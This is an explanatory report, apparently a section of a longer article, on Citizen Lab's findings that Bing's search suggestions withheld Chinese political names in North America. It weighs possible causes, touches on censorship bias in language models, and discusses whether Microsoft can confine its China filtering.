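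Kamyl Bazbaz, a DuckDuckGo spokesperson, told Vice that the company's policy was "to not actively censor anything unless legally required to do so". Bazbaz said DuckDuckGo had no assets in China and no relationship with the Chinese government, which had blocked the search engine since 2014. Bazbaz also said the company would work to correct its suggestions if it found they were not working properly. Bazbaz did not dispute the finding. A policy against active censorship would not stop DuckDuckGo from passing on omissions already present in Bing's data.

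## Why the filtering reached North America, and whether it can be confined to China

Knockel and Ruan had more success explaining how Bing removes a name than why it did so for people in North America.

### How the filter seems to work

Knockel and Ruan propose that Bing fetches more than the eight suggestions it can show and deletes those that match a forbidden pattern. If it fetched 20, for example, typing "xi" might produce five candidates about Xi Jinping and 15 about other things. Bing would delete the five and still have enough to fill its eight places, so the list would look normal. By "xi j", all 20 candidates would contain Xi's name, and deleting them would leave the list empty. In the American tests, the list went blank one keystroke earlier, after "xi" and a space.

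The filter patterns look crude. Programmers often write filters as regular expressions, which are formulas that describe strings of characters. The researchers suggest one for Hillary Clinton that matches her name only if a space or the end of the query comes next. It would delete "hillary clinton age" but miss "hillary clinton's age" and "hillary clinton-age". A similar pattern for Xi would explain why "xi jinping's" survived, and why typing "xi jinping" produced no suggestions but adding an apostrophe brought them back. The possessive versions presumably ranked too low for Bing to fetch them until the apostrophe ruled out everything else.

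This account doesn't explain why typing a space after "hillary clinton" restored ordinary suggestions, which the pattern should have deleted. The same happened in the United States with Jeff Widener, the Tank Man photographer. All three queries for Widener returned suggestions in Canada, but none did from an address in mainland China. Bing seems to have filtered only some inputs, and the researchers suspected that the reason might also explain how Chinese political filtering reached North America.

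Other patterns cause collateral censorship by removing unrelated names. A filter against "dick" removes Dick Van Dyke, who was the sixth most searched of the English-letter names censored in the US English locale, one place above Xi Jinping. Another, against "XXX", removes the rapper XXXTentacion, so it must match letters inside a longer word.

Such accidents can mislead anyone looking for a political motive. In 2022 the journalist Wenhao Ma noticed that Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, was restricting searches for "potato" just after a heated exchange between Xi and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname means "little potato". Citizen Lab found that Weibo's filter had caught the English word because it contains "pot". A similar accident can't explain why Bing didn't suggest "xi jinping", because a forbidden string of letters inside the name would also have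 blocked "xi jinping's".

### The comparison of 41 locales

The researchers next looked up Bing's suggestions in 41 locales for every name they had counted as censored anywhere, 1,178 in English letters and 342 in Chinese characters. Outside China, they used each region's default language.

For each name, the researchers counted the fewest changes needed to turn one locale's list of suggestions into another's. A change meant adding, removing or replacing a suggestion, or swapping two neighbouring ones. Two lists that differ only in the order of their first two suggestions are one change apart, while an empty list and a full one are eight apart. The researchers added up these distances over all the names and used a clustering method to group the locales with the most similar suggestions.

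Most of the groups followed geography and language. For English-letter names, Canada grouped with Britain, and the East Asian locales grouped with one another. But the United States grouped with the China international version, whether the researchers accessed that version from Toronto or Shaoxing, and the suggestions in this group were unlike those in every other locale. For Chinese-character names, the United States grouped with both versions of the China service when the researchers accessed them from Toronto. When they accessed them from Shaoxing, the two versions formed a separate group.

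The counts from the main experiment are further evidence that Bing was probably serving much the same suggestions under its US English and China international settings, though the researchers did not remark on it. From Toronto, the two settings had the same number of names without suggestions, both in English letters and in Chinese characters. In the later test of dates, both settings failed on the same three queries. Equal totals do not prove that the names were the same, but unrelated lists would be unlikely to match so closely.

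If so, the count of 30 Chinese-character political names censored in the United States is too low. By Chinese search counts, 49 political names passed the threshold but had no suggestions in the China international version, and most or all of them would have had none in the United States either.

Microsoft intended Bing's international version for people in China who search in English, and reusing the American engine would have been an easy way to build it. That would have brought American suggestions to China, but it does not explain how a Chinese political filter came to affect American suggestions, or why the American suggestions for names in Chinese characters also resembled those of Bing's domestic Chinese version.

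The comparison also cannot fully distinguish shared data from a shared filter. It used only names that Bing had withheld somewhere, and it counted two empty lists as identical, so a shared filter alone would make two locales look alike.

The filtering in Canada is harder to explain. Canada's English-letter suggestions did not resemble the American ones, and "june fourth" produced suggestions there, yet most of the Chinese-character names censored in the Canada English locale were political. A list shared between the United States and China therefore cannot fully explain the filtering.

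### Testing the possible causes

Microsoft's explanation, a misconfiguration, fits the American evidence fairly well. If one system supplied suggestions for both countries, a single wrong setting could have applied the Chinese filter to both. But a simple fault should have the same effect until someone repairs it, whereas the missing names changed over time, and "june fourth" was still missing after Microsoft said it had fixed the problem. Knockel and Ruan thought the filtering might emerge from a complex system rather than a fixed set of rules, in which case correcting one setting would not necessarily end it.

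Another theory concerns Bing's staff in China, who according to Reuters (2021) included some responsible for image-recognition software. Developers used to Chinese rules might think it proper to apply them everywhere, or might fail to notice when this happened by accident. TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, provides a precedent for the first possibility. It told moderators to censor videos about Tiananmen Square and Falun Gong although it had no users in China, and an executive later admitted that it had censored criticism of the Chinese government. For Bing, the second possibility seems more likely, because an engineer in China who types "xi j" and gets no suggestions sees roughly what Baidu would show, and may not report a bug. The Citizen Lab's experiments could not test this.

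Microsoft might also have filtered abroad to please Beijing and protect its business in China. Apple is known to have made concessions to stay there. But Knockel and Ruan found no explicit evidence that Microsoft had made such a deal, and they pointed out that it had quickly restored the Tank Man images in 2021. Most political names also reappeared in Bing's suggestions when Americans switched it to simplified Chinese, which doesn't fit the theory either.

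The remaining two theories concern the search data that suggestions depend on. If Bing's Chinese filter hides a dissident's name, fewer people in China will search for it. If Bing then pools Chinese and American searches, the name may drop out of the American suggestions too. Self-censorship could have the same effect without any filter, because people in China may be afraid to search for someone like Liu Xiaobo.

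Neither theory easily explains why Bing withheld Xi Jinping's name. People in China have no reason to avoid looking up their own president, and an empty suggestion box does not stop them from typing his name. The researchers concluded that search data could be only part of the explanation. By their own evidence, people search more for what Bing suggests, so filtering must reduce searches for Xi somewhat. But a shortage of searches should remove rare queries first, and Bing kept suggesting the misspelling "president xi jing" while withholding the correct version, which a filter explains much better.

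The language models behind chatbots learn from text gathered from the web, and Knockel has since studied whether censorship can reach them by a similar route. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested seven Western models between November 2024 and January 2025. It compared their answers about the same subjects in simplified characters, which prevail in mainland China, and in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. If censored web pages had shaped the models, the answers in simplified characters should read more like censored text.

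When the prompts were in Chinese, a classifier found this pattern in four of the seven models: GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini, and Llama 3.2. The two Claude models showed the reverse. Llama's answers also differed on the neutral nouns used as a control. Ahmed and colleagues could not firmly establish the cause because they knew little about the companies' training data.

Direct controls appear to have a larger effect than the language of the question. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions and found a larger gap between the two groups than between Chinese and English prompts. Censored data can therefore plausibly affect users abroad, but these studies found differences in how models answered, which is a different effect from one exact name missing from a list of search suggestions.

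### Can a company confine the filtering?

Knockel and Ruan argue from the Bing case that an internet platform cannot offer free speech to some of its users while heavily censoring others. They also cite three earlier cases.

The first also involved Microsoft. Until 2013, Skype and the Hong Kong-based TOM Group offered a Chinese version of Skype that censored and monitored text messages. The censorship and monitoring affected people abroad whenever they wrote to someone using that version. Logs containing private messages also became publicly accessible by mistake. The problem ended only when Microsoft stopped building censorship and surveillance into the product.

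WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, censors only accounts registered to mainland phone numbers, but Citizen Lab found that it also monitored messages between users outside China and used them to improve its censorship of people inside. Apple applied mainland China's political restrictions to the product engravings that customers could order in Taiwan and Hong Kong. After Citizen Lab reported this, Apple stopped in Taiwan but not in Hong Kong.

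These cases show that political filtering often spreads, but not that it must. Skype and WeChat connect people in China with people elsewhere, so filtering one side of a conversation inevitably affects the other. A search engine carries no such conversations. Apple's engravings are a closer parallel because the company applied one region's rules in another, and the correction in Taiwan shows that a company can undo this. The researchers also chose cases in which confinement had failed, so the cases provide little evidence of how often confinement succeeds.

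ByteDance runs Douyin for users inside China and TikTok for users outside. Users of one app cannot interact with users of the other, so neither app needs to apply two sets of rules to the same conversation. But TikTok's moderation rules show that a company may still moderate separate services in similar ways.

The best evidence against the broad claim comes from Citizen Lab itself. *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023), by Knockel, Ken Kato and Emile Dirks, compared censorship of search results on eight platforms available in China. It found that Bing was the only one whose measured censorship applied solely to users in mainland China. The other seven, all Chinese, applied theirs to everyone.

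Microsoft could therefore confine a large filter to China, at least while the researchers were testing it. That also counts against the appeasement theory, because a company that censored Americans to please Beijing would presumably start with the search results. The 2023 study did not test suggestions, so it does not show whether Microsoft had fixed them. Filtering can also still spread beyond China, as the Tank Man failure had shown two years earlier. There is good evidence that companies find filtering hard to confine, but saying that they cannot do it goes too far.

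### Filtering inside China

The same study's findings on Bing within China were much less favourable to Microsoft. Citizen Lab found more than 60,000 censorship rules across the eight platforms. Some block every result for a query, while others allow results only from approved sources, which for search engines generally means government websites and state-aligned media. A rule against a single common name can block more searches than dozens of rules against long phrases. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more searches.

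GreatFire made a similar accusation in 2014, according to The Next Web's *New research claims that Microsoft’s Bing censors heavily within China*. Microsoft told Fox News in 2023 that it had not yet fully analysed the new findings and would ask Citizen Lab for more information.

Chiu (2024), in *Microsoft Bing’s censorship in China is even “more extreme” than Chinese companies’*, reported on a second study from that year, which found that Bing's translation service in China also censored more than its Chinese competitors. Knockel told Rest of World, which published the article on 27 June, that if two sentences in a five-paragraph text mentioned Xi, the competitors would drop those sentences and translate the rest, while Bing would return nothing.

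Lantern (2024), a collection of notes on research papers, reports a total of 11,634 rules across five services and notes that Bing checked only the text a user entered, not the translation. Neither study found that this filtering had spread to North America, but both show how much filtering Microsoft would need to confine to China.

### Separating Bing or leaving China

One of the two remedies Knockel and Ruan suggest is for Microsoft to stop political censorship in China altogether, which would leave none to spread to other regions. But Microsoft would be breaking Chinese law and might lose its business there.

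Alternatively, Microsoft could split Bing into two separate operations, as it had recently done with LinkedIn, its professional network. The South China Morning Post reported that LinkedIn launched an app solely for China, without a social feed, in December 2021. Splitting Bing would address the apparent sharing of suggestions between the two countries, but it would also divide the internet further and might cut Chinese users off from foreign information.

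An easier step, which the researchers do not propose, would be for Microsoft to regularly run something like their test of dates in every region. This would not prevent the filtering from spreading beyond China, but Microsoft could find it before outsiders did.

In March 2024 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, urged Microsoft to consider withdrawing Bing from China. Gallagher (2024), in *US Senator Urges Microsoft to Pull Bing Out of China*, reported that this followed a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation into Bing's censorship there. Warner argued that American companies should not help China censor, according to Digital Watch's *US Senator calls on Microsoft to withdraw Bing from China*. A week later the Republican senator Marco Rubio told Bloomberg that there was "no defending censorship at the behest of the Chinese Communist Party", as Neowin reported.

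Microsoft defended keeping Bing in China by calling it the least censored search engine there and arguing that leaving would cut Chinese users off from information, according to The Register (2024). Windows Report's *Microsoft unites political parties over Bing’s China-backed censorship* (2024) also reported the argument about leaving.

The argument about access has some merit, since the main alternatives are Chinese search engines that also censor. But the claim that Bing censors less than they do is doubtful. Although Bing had fewer censorship rules than Baidu in 2023, a user searching for political subjects was more likely to trigger one of Bing's rules.
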